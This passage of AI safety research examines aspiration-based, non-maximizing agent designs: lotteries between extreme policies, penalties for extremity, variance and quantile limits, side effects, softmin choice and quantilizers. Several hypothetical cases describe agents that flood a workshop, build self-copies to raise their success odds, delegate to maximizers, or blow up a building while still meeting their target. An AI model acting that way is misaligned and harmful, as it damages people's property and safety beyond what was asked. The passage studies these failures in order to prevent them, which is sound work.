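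Dima and colleagues illustrate this with a video of a run on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent starts on the central square and has ten time steps. In each step, it can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Each square has two fixed values, drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, and the agent receives the values of the square it moves to. The video's coordinates move along with what the agent has received, which makes any drift visible. With the schedule above, the aspiration set shrinks smoothly to a point inside the original set, so the agent fulfils its aspiration in this run as well as on average. But this is only one run, and we can't tell how much the schedule contributed without a second run that omits it.

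Chance events in the environment also cause drift, and the planner doesn't correct for them. Take the earlier agent with 20 opportunities, a success probability of 0.9 and a target of 9, and suppose the state records only the number of opportunities left. If the agent tries once and then rescales, its new target is 8.1 whether the attempt succeeded or failed, because the rule uses the expected gain of 0.9 rather than the actual gain. After three failures its target is 6.3, which is also the total it can now expect to finish with.

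An agent that subtracts would still want 9 after three failures. The table compares three agents, of which the first averages less than a ten-millionth below 9 and the other two average 9.

| Rule | What the agent does after ten failed attempts in a row | Runs with a total of exactly 9 | Runs with 7 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract what has arrived | Tries at every remaining opportunity | almost all | almost none |
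| Clip for actions, rescale after outcomes | Stops trying | 39% | 7% |
| Rescale for both | Keeps trying half the time | 18% | 25% |

The agent in the second row makes exactly ten attempts in every run, however they turn out. It then sits at the lower end of its interval, having gained nothing from them. The agent in the last row always stays in the middle of its interval and has by far the least reliable total. The agent in the first row almost always gets what the user asked for, but it has to move towards the boundary to make up for bad luck. A designer therefore can't have both full correction and a fixed distance from the boundary.

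For a task that happens only once, the first agent seems preferable. The two requirements allow it as long as the subtracted targets are feasible, and a planner could fall back on rescaling when they aren't. But the planner would have to check every state that might follow before choosing between the rules, so it would lose the advantage of computing only the state that does follow. Dima and colleagues suggest reducing the variance in a different way, by preferring actions whose action-aspirations are close to the current state-aspiration. This limits the drift caused by the agent's choices, but it doesn't undo an unlucky outcome.

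Subtraction also tolerates errors in the agent's estimates better than rescaling does. *Aspiration based q learning* explains that an agent that underestimates the value of its actions may collect too much at first, but if it subtracts what it receives from its target, the target falls below zero and the agent can stop collecting. Rescaling needs accurate values for both ends of the interval, because an error in either one makes every later target wrong.

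### Rules that change the goal

So far, the original aspiration set has remained the standard of success throughout the task. But the older literature on satisficing mostly studies people and learning systems that revise the standard. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) quotes the economist Herbert Simon's 1955 description, in which a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. In the long run, this ensures that some option is satisfactory.

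A learner that doesn't know what is feasible may need to adjust its aspirations as outcomes arrive. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports that a satisficing learner's exploration doesn't settle if its aspiration level is too high, and examines what happens when the learner adjusts the level based on its observations. In *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025), players revise their aspiration levels after each reward, but more slowly than they revise their strategies. A planner with a correct model can check in advance whether an aspiration is feasible. If it isn't, the planner can ask the user for a different one, so it doesn't need to lower the aspiration itself.

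Reinhard Selten developed a version for several goals at once in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (*Journal of Mathematical Psychology*, 1998), and explains the procedure in a lecture, *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011). A decision-maker has several goal variables, such as profit and market share, and a grid of possible levels for each. The goals are ranked by urgency, with no exchange rate between them. If the current combination of levels is feasible, the decision-maker raises the most urgent one by a step, or a less urgent one if that fails. If the combination isn't feasible, the decision-maker lowers one level until it is. The process ends at a feasible combination that no single step can improve. Selten reports that people who ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods largely behaved this way.

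This procedure has much in common with aspiration sets, since it keeps the goals separate and never adds them into a score, but it leads to the boundary. In the three-day triangle, with whole-number levels and the first metric more urgent, a decision-maker who starts at (1, 1) moves to (2, 1) and stops there, on the long side. One who starts at the unattainable (3, 3) and retreats in the second metric ends up at (3, 0), a corner. Selten's decision-maker can't keep a target in the interior, because the procedure assumes that a higher level of every goal variable is better.

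## Can a target inside the region still be met by extreme behaviour?

An aspiration set restricts an average over many runs, so an agent can meet a moderate target with runs that are all extreme. SatisfIA says that such goals reduce the likelihood of extreme actions. Any such reduction has to come from how the agent pursues its target, because placing the target inside the region doesn't guarantee it.

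### Maximize or minimize, by lottery

Suppose there is a single metric whose feasible interval runs from *V*<sub>min</sub> to *V*<sub>max</sub>, and the target is *E*. The agent can maximize for the whole task with probability

*p* = (*E* − *V*<sub>min</sub>) / (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)

and minimize for the whole task otherwise. Its expected total is *pV*<sub>max</sub> + (1 − *p*)*V*<sub>min</sub>, which equals *E*. Heitzig (2024), in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a series of posts from the SatisfIA project, includes this as a "trivial guarantee": an agent that knows how its environment works can meet a target if and only if the target is feasible.

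The series also warns that an agent that behaved like this would be catastrophic. If a user asked for a pre-industrial climate, measured by global mean temperature, the agent might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The earlier system can set the temperature anywhere from 10 degrees below the pre-industrial level to 30 degrees above it. To hit a target of one degree of warming, it would heat the planet by 30 degrees with probability 27.5% and cool it by 10 degrees with probability 72.5%. The expected warming would be exactly one degree, but every run would miss the target by at least 11 degrees.

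Moving the target further inside makes this worse. If the actual total *W* always lies between *a* and *b*, then (*W* − *a*)(*b* − *W*) is never negative. Averaging it over all runs gives

variance of *W* ≤ (*E* − *a*)(*b* − *E*).

The lottery between the two extremes reaches this limit. The limit is highest when *E* is halfway between *a* and *b*, so a central target allows bigger gambles than one near the edge. In the climate example, the lottery's standard deviation is about 6 degrees for a target of 29, 18 degrees for a target of 1, and 20 degrees for the midpoint of 10.

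With several metrics, the agent randomly picks one of up to *d* + 1 corner policies. In the fruit errand, 10 pieces for 15 euros is well inside the quadrilateral, but the robot can meet this target by staying at home with probability 1/2 and buying the discount crate or the delicatessen crate with probability 1/4 each. All three plans are corners of the quadrilateral, just as AAA, BBB and CCC are corners in the three-day triangle's lottery.

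An agent could draw one of the reference policies at random, using the mixing weights of a point in the aspiration set as probabilities, and follow it to the end. This would fulfil the aspiration without further planning, and the planner of Dima and colleagues already computes everything needed for the lottery.

A designer can't prevent this by forbidding lotteries at the start. Main and Randour recall Kuhn's theorem, by which an agent that randomizes step by step and remembers its history can imitate any lottery over whole policies, and vice versa. For example, the climate system could randomize only its first action and then continue in the same direction.

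### Extreme actions at every step

The agent could also make a new random choice at each step, taking the maximizing action with a fixed probability *p′* and the minimizing action otherwise. As *p′* rises from 0 to 1, the expected total moves continuously from its minimum to its maximum, so some value of *p′* must make the expected total equal the target. According to Heitzig's series, it is unclear how to compute this value in practice. In a small model, one could approximate it by trial and error, calculating the expected total for each guess.

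An orchard task from the series shows how this differs from a single lottery. An agent has a week to end up with 14 more apples than it started with. Each day it can harvest or eat up to six apples, so its net change for the week can be anything from −42 to 42, assuming it starts with enough apples to eat.

| Policy | Change per day | Total for the week | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery at the start | +6 every day (probability 2/3) or −6 every day | 42 or −42 | 39.6 |
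| A new lottery each day | +6 (probability 2/3) or −6 | −42, −30, −18, …, 42 | 15.0 |
| Two apples a day | +2 | 14 | 0 |

All three policies have an expected total of 14. The daily lottery's total is much less extreme than the single lottery's, because good and bad days partly cancel out. Over *T* days, its standard deviation grows with the square root of *T*, while the single lottery's grows with *T*. But the agent still takes an extreme action every day and keeps switching between extremes. Heitzig's series describes this behaviour as less predictable and presumably undesirable. Which lottery is worse depends on the source of the harm. For the climate, a single lottery is worse if the harm comes from the final temperature, and a daily one might be worse if it comes from abrupt changes.

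### Two penalties for extremes

An obvious remedy is to penalize anything close to an extreme and let the agent choose the action with the smallest penalty. Heitzig tries two such penalties in the orchard.

The squared extremity of aspiration looks at where an action's target lies within that action's feasible interval. If *λ* is its relative position, from 0 at the lower end to 1 at the upper end, the penalty is

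4(*λ* − 1/2)².

This is 0 in the middle of the interval and 1 at either end. The project calls the change in a metric during one step "Delta". The squared extremity of Delta uses the same formula, but *λ* is now the relative position of the action's immediate effect among the effects of all available actions. In the orchard, harvesting or eating six apples has a penalty of 1, and doing nothing has a penalty of 0.

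If the agent harvests *a* apples on the first day, six days remain, and the week's total can still be anything from *a* − 36 to *a* + 36. The target of 14 is inside this interval for every possible *a*, and the extremity of aspiration is ((14 − *a*)/36)². This penalty is smallest at *a* = 6, the largest possible harvest. The agent then needs eight more apples, so it harvests six on the second day and two on the third, and rests for the remaining four days.

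An agent that minimizes the extremity of Delta does the opposite. It does nothing for four days, since doing nothing has no penalty and the target is still within reach. On the fifth day it needs 14 apples in three days, so it has to harvest at least two. It harvests exactly two, and then has to harvest six on each of the last two days.

According to Heitzig, adding the two penalties doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent still harvests six apples on the first day. But that calculation adds the raw squared distances, (14 − *a*)² + *a*², without scaling them to the range from 0 to 1 as the definitions require. With the proper scaling, the extremity of Delta has much more weight at first, and the agent starts slowly.

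| What the agent minimizes each day | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Extremity of aspiration | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extremity of Delta | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of the raw squares | 6, 4, 2, 1, then 0 or 1 a day until it has 14 |
| Sum of the scaled penalties | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |

The scaled sum avoids the maximum harvest, but it still leaves most of the harvesting to the last two days. In every row, the agent always ends the week with exactly 14 apples, so only its actions are extreme.

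### Why the penalties fail

Heitzig attributes the problem to these rules looking only one step ahead. This explanation is right for the extremity of Delta, because resting incurs no penalty today and the rule doesn't count the two days of maximum harvest that follow. If the agent instead minimized the sum of this penalty over the week, it would harvest two apples every day, because the penalty grows with the square of the harvest. The weekly sum would be 0.78, compared with 2.11 for the agent that procrastinates.

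Looking ahead wouldn't help with the extremity of aspiration, though. After the first day, the agent needs at least eight more apples, and after the second at least two more. The sequence 6, 6, 2 reaches both minimums and then keeps the remaining target at zero, so it has the smallest possible penalty on each day and over the whole week. Because the middle of every later interval is "no further change", the rule gives the agent a reason to finish early, using extreme actions now to keep later aspirations central.

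There is a one-step rule that works in this task. Among several ways to combine penalties, Heitzig mentions using only the largest of them, which prevents a low value of one from making up for a high value of another, but doesn't try it in the orchard. On the first day, the extremity of aspiration falls as the harvest increases and the extremity of Delta rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

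(14 − *a*)/36 = *a*/6,

which gives *a* = 2. The same calculation on any later day gives the number of apples still needed divided by the number of days left, so the agent harvests two apples every day.

This works because the feasible interval reflects how much the agent could still do in later steps. It doesn't reflect how risky those steps are or what the agent will actually do in them. The orchard is also unusually regular, because every day offers the same actions and nothing is random.

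### Leaving the target where it is

Another approach is to make the agent prefer actions that don't change its target. Heitzig proposes measuring the change by the squared deviation of aspiration, which is the squared difference between an action's target and the current one, divided by the squared width of the current feasible interval. Without that division, the average squared difference over the agent's possible choices is at most the variance of the total.

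In the orchard, this is enough to block the lottery between 42 and −42. An agent that aims for 42 with probability 2/3 and for −42 otherwise has an average squared difference of

2/3 × 28² + 1/3 × 56² = 1,568,

which is the lottery's entire variance. An agent that leaves its target alone whenever it can, as the project's planner does, ends the week with 14 apples in every run. But the rule says nothing about individual actions. The plans 6, 6, 2 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 both have a deviation of zero throughout.

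The rule also doesn't account for risks that come from the environment. In the apple-market errand, taking the bus leaves the robot's target at 2.5 apples, so the deviation is zero. A lottery between staying at home and walking changes the target, so the bus scores better under the rule, even though it makes the total less predictable.

When there are several metrics, Dima and colleagues suggest using the Hausdorff distance between the action-aspiration and the state-aspiration. This is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point of the other, so it reflects shrinking as well as movement. In the three-day task, the action-aspiration for A that sticks out of the original square has a distance of about 0.58, while the half-width set inside the square has a distance of about 0.63. An agent that minimized this distance would therefore choose the first set, which allows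 more drift.

Heitzig objects to strictly minimizing the deviation for two reasons. Few actions may have a small deviation, particularly late in a task, which leaves little room to choose among them using other safety criteria. Many members of the project also suspect that randomization makes an agent safer because, as Dima and colleagues put it, a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". Both sources therefore recommend a softmin rule, which makes actions with a larger penalty exponentially less likely without ruling them out. Heitzig also shows how to set the rule's strength so that the action with the smallest penalty is always a fixed number of times as likely as the one with the largest.

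An agent can randomize between actions without making its total less reliable, because only randomizing between different targets adds variance. In the orchard, the agent could choose each day's harvest at random from all the actions that still allow it to reach 14, and it would end with exactly 14 apples.

All of this assumes that moderate actions are available. If the robot makes only one decision on the fruit errand, choosing between the four plans, no single plan yields 10 pieces for 15 euros. Every policy that meets the target then chooses at random among plans at the corners of the region. A rule for choosing among policies can't change that, so the robot would need a new option, such as buying ten loose pieces.

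### Calculating the variance

A more thorough approach is to calculate the variance that each action would lead to. Suppose a step changes the metrics by *f*, and the rest of the task adds *R*. Since |*f* + *R*|² = |*f*|² + 2*f* · *R* + |*R*|², the planner can work backwards with the recursion

*M* = average of ( |*f*|² + 2*f* · *V′* + *M′* ),

where *M* is the expected squared length of the future total, and *V′* and *M′* are the expected future total and the expected squared length after the step. Subtracting the squared length of the expected total from *M* gives the variance. For the bus, *M′* at the market is 3/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 36 = 15.75. The robot gets there two thirds of the time, so *M* is 10.5, and subtracting 2.5² leaves 4.25. This calculation reveals the risk that the deviation rule missed.

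The drawback is that the planner has to work out how the agent will behave later. The basic algorithm of Dima and colleagues draws one set of candidate actions and computes probabilities only for those. Trying all the sets could require one linear program for each combination, up to 625 in a state with five actions and two metrics. A variant in their supplement first averages the action-aspirations in each direction, then solves a single linear program. The planner still has to repeat this for every state the agent might reach and every aspiration set it might have there, and an agent that learns from experience needs an additional round of learning.

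Finding the policy with the lowest variance is harder still. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) prove in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has a mean above one limit and a variance below another. Their proof uses a task that ends immediately with a total of zero half the time. Otherwise, the agent adds or subtracts each whole number in a list. The variance can be zero only if this total is also always zero, which requires splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums, a well-known hard problem. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that there was no efficient approach to mean-variance problems for rewards that accumulate over a finite horizon, then proposes one.

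Fixing the mean makes the problem easier. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Xia, 2017) considers endless tasks in which later rewards count for less, and allows the mean to be any constant rather than only the best achievable value. The problem then becomes an ordinary one with a different reward, and a deterministic policy does at least as well as any randomized policy with the required mean. This suggests that reliability doesn't usually require randomization, although an agent still has to randomize if no deterministic policy hits the target.

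To keep the variance low, an agent also needs to know what it has received so far. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an example in which an action yields 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If it adds 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, the total is always exactly 1. The project's rescaling rule ignores the first result, so the total has a variance of 1/2.

However, Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that a decision-maker who does unexpectedly well at first may then actively seek losses to keep the variance small. A user would want a thermostat to offset deviations in this way, but it is harder to justify a robot burning banknotes after an unexpected discount because its target was to spend exactly 15 euros.

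### Other criteria that look ahead

Dima and colleagues also propose two criteria that concern the agent's whole future behaviour without referring to the metrics. One, the disordering potential of a state, is the greatest unpredictability, measured as entropy, that the agent could cause from there. It can steer an agent away from states in which a malfunction could do a lot of damage, but it doesn't necessarily discourage extreme totals. In the orchard, the same 13 actions are available every day, however many apples the agent has, so the disordering potential is the same after every action and can't be used to distinguish two apples a day from a lottery between 42 and −42.

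The other criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people who do similar tasks. It sums the logarithms of the ratios of the agent's probabilities to the default policy's. Suppose the default policy harvests two apples on 30% of days and six apples on 1% of days. An agent that always harvests two has a penalty of about 1.2 per day, compared with 4.6 for an agent that always harvests six. This criterion discourages both lotteries and bursts of work if they are rare in the default policy. However, the designer needs a suitable default policy, and the agent will tend to copy any extreme behaviour in that policy.

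### Making the spread part of the target

The remaining option is to put a limit on the spread into the aspiration set itself. This is possible because the squared total can serve as an additional metric. If the agent has received *W* so far and then receives *r*, the square grows by

(*W* + *r*)² − *W*² = 2*Wr* + *r*²,

which is an ordinary change in a metric as long as the state records *W*. The expected square is then an expected total like any other. A user who wants 14 apples with a standard deviation of at most 3 can ask for an expected total of 14 and an expected square of at most 14² + 3² = 205.

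If the user accepts a range of means, a direct limit on the variance is unsuitable because randomising between two behaviours that meet the limit can break it. Always harvesting 12 apples and always harvesting 16 both have a variance of zero, but a coin toss between them has a variance of 4. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the set of achievable pairs of mean and variance need not be convex, whereas the set of achievable pairs of mean and expected square is always a polytope. The user can instead limit the average squared distance from 14, which is a linear condition on the mean and the expected square and keeps the variance within the same limit.

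Recording the running total makes the problem much larger. The orchard agent's total can have up to 85 different values by the end of the week. That is manageable for one metric, but eight such metrics could have up to 85⁸ combinations, or about 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The planner's computation would then no longer grow only polynomially with the number of metrics.

With the new metric, the lottery is no longer in the interior. In the orchard, a plan that always yields *x* apples is at the point (*x*, *x*²), and mixtures of these points fill the new feasible region. For a mean of 14, the expected square can be anywhere from 196 to 1,764, and the lottery between 42 and −42 is on the region's upper edge. Capping the expected square below 1,764 limits the spread and so excludes the lottery, and a low cap also excludes everything similar. The agent shouldn't avoid the lower edge, however, because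 the plan that always harvests exactly 14 apples is at a corner there.

A limit on the variance still allows rare extremes. By Cantelli's inequality, if the variance is at most *v*, the probability that the total exceeds its mean by *k* or more is at most *v*/(*v* + *k*²). With a standard deviation of 3, the orchard agent could end up with 42 apples in about 1% of runs. A climate system with a target of one degree and a standard deviation of half a degree could cause 30 degrees of warming with a probability of up to 1 in 3,365, which is far too high.

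A user can also limit quantiles. Heitzig's series gives the example of a household that wants 26 apples in stock on average, with a standard deviation of at most 3 and a 5% quantile of at least 10. The quantile limit is redundant here because, by Cantelli's inequality, the other two conditions already keep the probability of fewer than 10 apples below 3.4%. A quantile limit constrains the probability of an event, so it fits into an aspiration set if the state records the running total. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) deals with several such limits on several quantities at once, which earlier work had mostly not attempted.

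A quantile limit restricts how often bad outcomes happen but not how bad they are. If at most 5% of runs may end with more than 18 apples, all of the runs in that 5% may end with 42. Conditional value-at-risk is the average over a given share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%, so it also reflects how bad they are. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows how to maximize conditional value-at-risk by adding a statistic of past rewards to the state and working with the whole distribution of returns. An aspiration-based agent would only have to keep this average within a limit.

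The user can rule out extreme totals completely by adding a metric that is 1 if the total is outside an acceptable range and 0 otherwise, and asking for an expected value of zero. This expected value is the probability of an extreme total, which can't be lower than zero, so the aspiration set lies on the boundary of the feasible region. In the orchard, the agent would still have many ways to fulfil it, including every sequence of harvests that adds up to 14. But if chance plays a larger part, a probability of zero may be impossible, and the user then has to decide how much risk of an extreme total to accept.

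## What happens to quantities the target leaves out?

An aspiration set can limit the mean, spread and extremes of the metrics it contains, but nothing else. A robot that brings home ten pieces of fruit for 7.50 euros may have trampled a flower bed on the way, and its metrics would be the same if it had walked around the bed. How likely such damage is depends on how the agent chooses among the policies that meet its target.

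### Edge instantiation

Edge instantiation is the tendency of best-scoring solutions to be unintended extremes. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others illustrate it with an agent that is asked to fill a cauldron. This should take four buckets of water, but the agent floods the workshop. The simplest explanation is that its score rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. Yudkowsky also argues that if the user forbids one extreme, the agent usually moves to another. For example, if the user forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it can build small helpers that flood the workshop instead.

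The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that an optimizer tends to push the variables its objective ignores to extreme values. Suppose a machine has to make as many smiley badges as possible from a kilogram of plastic, and the smallest badge it can make weighs a milligram. It will make a million one-milligram badges, even though the user never mentioned size, because bigger badges would use plastic that could have gone into more badges.

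A target inside the feasible region removes this pressure. If the machine has to make ten badges, each can weigh anything from a milligram to 100 grams. But the target still allows tiny badges, so if the designer adds a harmless-sounding preference for using little plastic, the machine will make ten badges that are almost too small to see.

Satisficing is a proposed fix for edge instantiation, but it can fail in two ways in the cauldron example. In the first, the agent scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, and it maximizes its expected score. It may build copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, just to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. An aspiration set with an upper limit avoids this, because an agent that accepts any success probability between 98% and 99% has no reason to build the copies.

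In the second case, the agent accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Pouring in four buckets and flooding the workshop both qualify. Suppose one stage of the agent's search ranks plans by how little disk space they need, and the flooding plan needs less because it is shorter. The agent then floods the workshop, even though its final choice doesn't maximize anything.

The target of an aspiration-based agent also doesn't constrain the quantities it leaves out. If the target is 3.9 to 4.1 buckets of water in the cauldron, water on the floor doesn't count. A plan that floods the room but leaves four buckets in the cauldron meets the target, and any stage that ranks plans might select it.

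A satisficer may also delegate its task to a maximizer, since maximizing is a good way to get at least a certain amount. Delegating to a maximizer of the same metric wouldn't work for an agent with an interior target, because the maximizer would overshoot. But the agent could still delegate to a machine that hits the target as precisely as possible by any available means.

### A side effect in the three-day task

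Suppose each of the actions A, B and C in the three-day task has a clean version and a dirty version. The dirty version produces one unit of waste, which isn't among the metrics. If we plot waste on a third axis, the triangle of feasible totals becomes a prism of height 3.

An agent with the target (1, 1) can do A, B and C once each. Its policy is at (1, 1, 0) if it always uses the clean version and at (1, 1, 3) if it always uses the dirty version. Both policies are at the same interior point of the triangle, but the dirty one is on the top face of the prism, and no policy in this task produces more waste.

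The target's position makes no difference here, because waste can be anywhere from 0 to 3 at every point of the triangle. In other tasks, moving the target inward can make the worst case worse. Let *U*(*x*) be the largest expected amount of the unmeasured quantity among policies with an expected total of *x*, and let *L*(*x*) be the smallest. For any two feasible points *b* and *c*, a lottery between their policies shows that

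*U*((1 − *t*)*b* + *tc*) ≥ (1 − *t*)*U*(*b*) + *tU*(*c*).

The opposite inequality holds for *L*, so the range of possible side effects between two points is at least as wide as the weighted average of the ranges at those points. The extra freedom of an interior target can therefore include freedom to cause side effects. For example, suppose only C has a dirty version. An agent on the long side of the triangle never takes C, so it produces no waste, while an agent with the target (1, 1) may produce up to one unit.

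Once the user knows about the waste, they can add it as a third metric with its own limit. That solves the problem for waste but not for noise, broken vases or whatever else the user hasn't thought of.

### What strict optimization does with the freedom

A designer could give the agent a secondary criterion that measures damage in general, instead of listing every possible side effect, and have it choose the least damaging policy that meets the target. But an agent that strictly minimizes this measure becomes an optimizer again.

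Suppose the criterion is linear, meaning it is the expected total of some other quantity, such as waste. If the agent must hit an exact target *t* in *d* metrics while maximizing or minimizing the criterion, at least one optimal policy is a lottery over at most *d* + 1 deterministic policies.

To prove this, treat the criterion as an additional metric. By Lemma 1, some lottery over the deterministic memoryless policies achieves any feasible combination of expected totals. Let *V*<sub>*i*</sub> be the expected total of the *i*-th deterministic policy in the original metrics, *G*<sub>*i*</sub> its value on the criterion, and *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> its probability in the lottery. The agent has to maximize

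∑ *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>*G*<sub>*i*</sub>, subject to ∑ *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>*V*<sub>*i*</sub> = *t*, ∑ *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1 and *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0.

(To minimize the criterion, reverse the sign of every *G*<sub>*i*</sub>.) Suppose an optimal lottery gives positive probability to more than *d* + 1 policies.

1. Look for numbers *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>, one for each policy in the lottery, with ∑ *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>*V*<sub>*i*</sub> = 0 and ∑ *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> = 0. These are *d* + 1 linear equations with more than *d* + 1 unknowns, so they have a solution in which not all the numbers are zero.
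2. Change each probability from *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> to *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *εδ*<sub>*i*</sub>. If *ε* is close enough to zero, whether positive or negative, the result is still a lottery that hits the target.
3. The criterion changes by *ε* ∑ *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>*G*<sub>*i*</sub>. This must be zero, because otherwise a positive or a negative *ε* would improve on the optimum.
4. We can therefore increase *ε* without affecting the criterion until one of the probabilities reaches zero. The new lottery is just as good and contains one policy fewer.

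Repeating these steps reduces the number of policies to at most *d* + 1. More generally, linear programs have optimal "basic" solutions with no more non-zero variables than equations. Dima and colleagues use basic solutions to select their *d* + 1 reference policies.

The result limits how much the agent needs to randomize. In the earlier problem with twenty states, three actions per state and two metrics, the occupancy measures form a 40-dimensional polytope. At least one optimal policy lies on a face of this polytope with at most two dimensions. This policy randomizes in at most two of the twenty states and takes a fixed action in each of the others.

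Other optimal policies may randomize more. But unless the criterion has the same value for every policy that meets the target, all the optimal policies are on the boundary of the polytope, so each of them never uses at least one combination of state and action. Each also maximizes some weighted sum of the *d* metrics and the criterion, even though the agent's target is in the interior.

Replacing the exact target with a set doesn't help, because whatever the agent chooses, its expected total is still some exact point in the set, and the argument applies to that point. The criterion may also determine which point this is. For instance, a robot that may buy 9 to 11 pieces of fruit and tries to carry as little as possible will aim for 9.

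None of this is a problem if the criterion captures the harm perfectly. In the three-day task, for example, an agent that minimizes waste uses only clean actions. But if the criterion leaves something out, optimizing it can lead to edge instantiation, just as optimizing an ordinary objective can.

### Choosing softly

This is why Dima and colleagues recommend the softmin rule for safety criteria too. Each criterion gives an action *a* a penalty *g*<sub>*j*</sub>(*a*), and the agent draws a candidate action with a probability proportional to

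exp(−*β* ∑ *α*<sub>*j*</sub>*g*<sub>*j*</sub>(*a*)).

The weights *α*<sub>*j*</sub> determine how much each criterion counts, and *β* determines how strongly the agent favours actions with low penalties. If *β* is zero, the agent ignores the penalties and every action is equally likely. If *β* is very large, the agent almost always picks an action with the smallest total penalty. The agent fulfils its aspiration either way, because the planner works out how to mix the candidates after it has drawn them.

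One of these criteria is disordering potential, the greatest unpredictability the agent could cause. The planner computes it backwards from the end of the task, where it is zero:

*H*(*s*) = log ∑<sub>*a*</sub> exp(*H*(*s*, *a*)).

Here *H*(*s*, *a*) is the average potential of the states that may follow action *a*, plus the entropy of the chance event that determines which one follows. In a task without chance, *H*(*s*) is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still possible.

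Suppose a robot with ten steps left can enter a cupboard, where it will have two options at each step, or a control room, where it will have ten. The cupboard allows 1,024 possible sequences and the control room ten billion. If disordering potential is the only criterion and *β* is 1, each room's probability is inversely proportional to its number of sequences, so the robot is almost ten million times as likely to pick the cupboard at random. This effect is intended, because a faulty robot can do less damage in a cupboard.

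But the potential is lowest where nothing more can happen. If the robot could blow up the building and itself, and the explosion were perfectly predictable, the potential afterwards would be zero. An agent that strictly minimized disordering potential would prefer this to the cupboard. The softmin rule with *β* = 1 would make the explosion 1,024 times as likely as the cupboard. A smaller *β* would reduce this ratio, but it would also make the control room more likely. The designer therefore needs another criterion that penalizes destruction.

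Divergence from a default policy could be such a criterion if the policy imitates people, who rarely blow up buildings. Calculating it requires the probability that the agent will take an action, which isn't available yet when the planner picks candidates. Dima and colleagues suggest an estimate such as 1/(*d* + 2), an equal share for each of the *d* + 2 candidates. Because the estimate is the same for every action, the penalty for the current step depends only on how often the default policy takes the action.

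Suppose people use the front stairs 60% of the time and the back stairs 40% of the time, and the choice doesn't affect later penalties. An agent that strictly minimizes the divergence will always use the front stairs. Under the softmin rule with *β* = 1, the agent draws its candidates in the same 60/40 split as people. With *β* = 2, the probability of drawing the front stairs rises to about 69%.

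If the planner could use the agent's true probabilities instead of an estimate, the divergence would no longer be linear, and the *d* + 1 result wouldn't apply. Minimizing the divergence would generally spread the agent's choices over everything the default policy does, as far as the target allowed. So strict optimization is less of a problem for criteria that reward variety.

To see how much protection a soft choice provides, suppose 1,000 plans meet the target and the best-scoring plan is ten times as likely to be chosen as each of the others.

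| Plans that meet the target | Chance of harm with strict optimization | Chance of harm with softmin |
|---|---|---|
| The best-scoring plan is harmful and the other 999 are safe | 100% | 1% |
| The best-scoring plan is safe and the other 999 are harmful | 0% | 99% |

Softmin protects against a flaw in the criterion if harmful plans are rare, but does a lot of damage if they are common. Even a small risk adds up over many decisions. If an agent makes 100 independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful decision is about 63%.

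### Quantilizers

A quantilizer also chooses at random, but from a distribution that the designer trusts. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the agent sorts its actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent of a distribution *γ*. *γ* could, for instance, weight actions by how likely a person is to take them, so bizarre plans would remain unlikely even if they scored extremely well.

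Taylor proves a limit on the harm. If the agent chooses from the top tenth, its expected cost is at most ten times the expected cost of following *γ*, and if it chooses from the top hundredth, at most a hundred times. The reason is simple. An agent that keeps a fraction *q* of the distribution picks an action *a* with a probability of at most *γ*(*a*)/*q*. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most

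∑ (*γ*(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) ∑ *γ*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The bound holds even if nobody knows the cost, so it covers unmeasured side effects too. According to MIRI, quantilization is also optimal among strategies that limit costs in this way.

An aspiration-based agent could obtain a similar guarantee by drawing whole plans from a trusted distribution and keeping the first one whose expected total is in the aspiration set. If a fraction *q* of the distribution meets the aspiration, then by the same calculation the agent's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution.

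This gives a reason to place the aspiration set where trusted behaviour usually ends up. In the 20-step yes-or-no task, suppose the trusted policy tosses a coin at every step. About half of all sequences have a total from 9 to 11, so an agent with this aspiration has at most about twice the expected cost of tossing coins. Only about one sequence in 5,000 has a total from 18 to 20, so for that aspiration the limit is about 5,000 times the expected cost of tossing coins. The limit depends on how far the set is from normal behaviour, not how far it is from the boundary. If the trusted policy nearly always chose yes, the best place for the set would be near the upper end.

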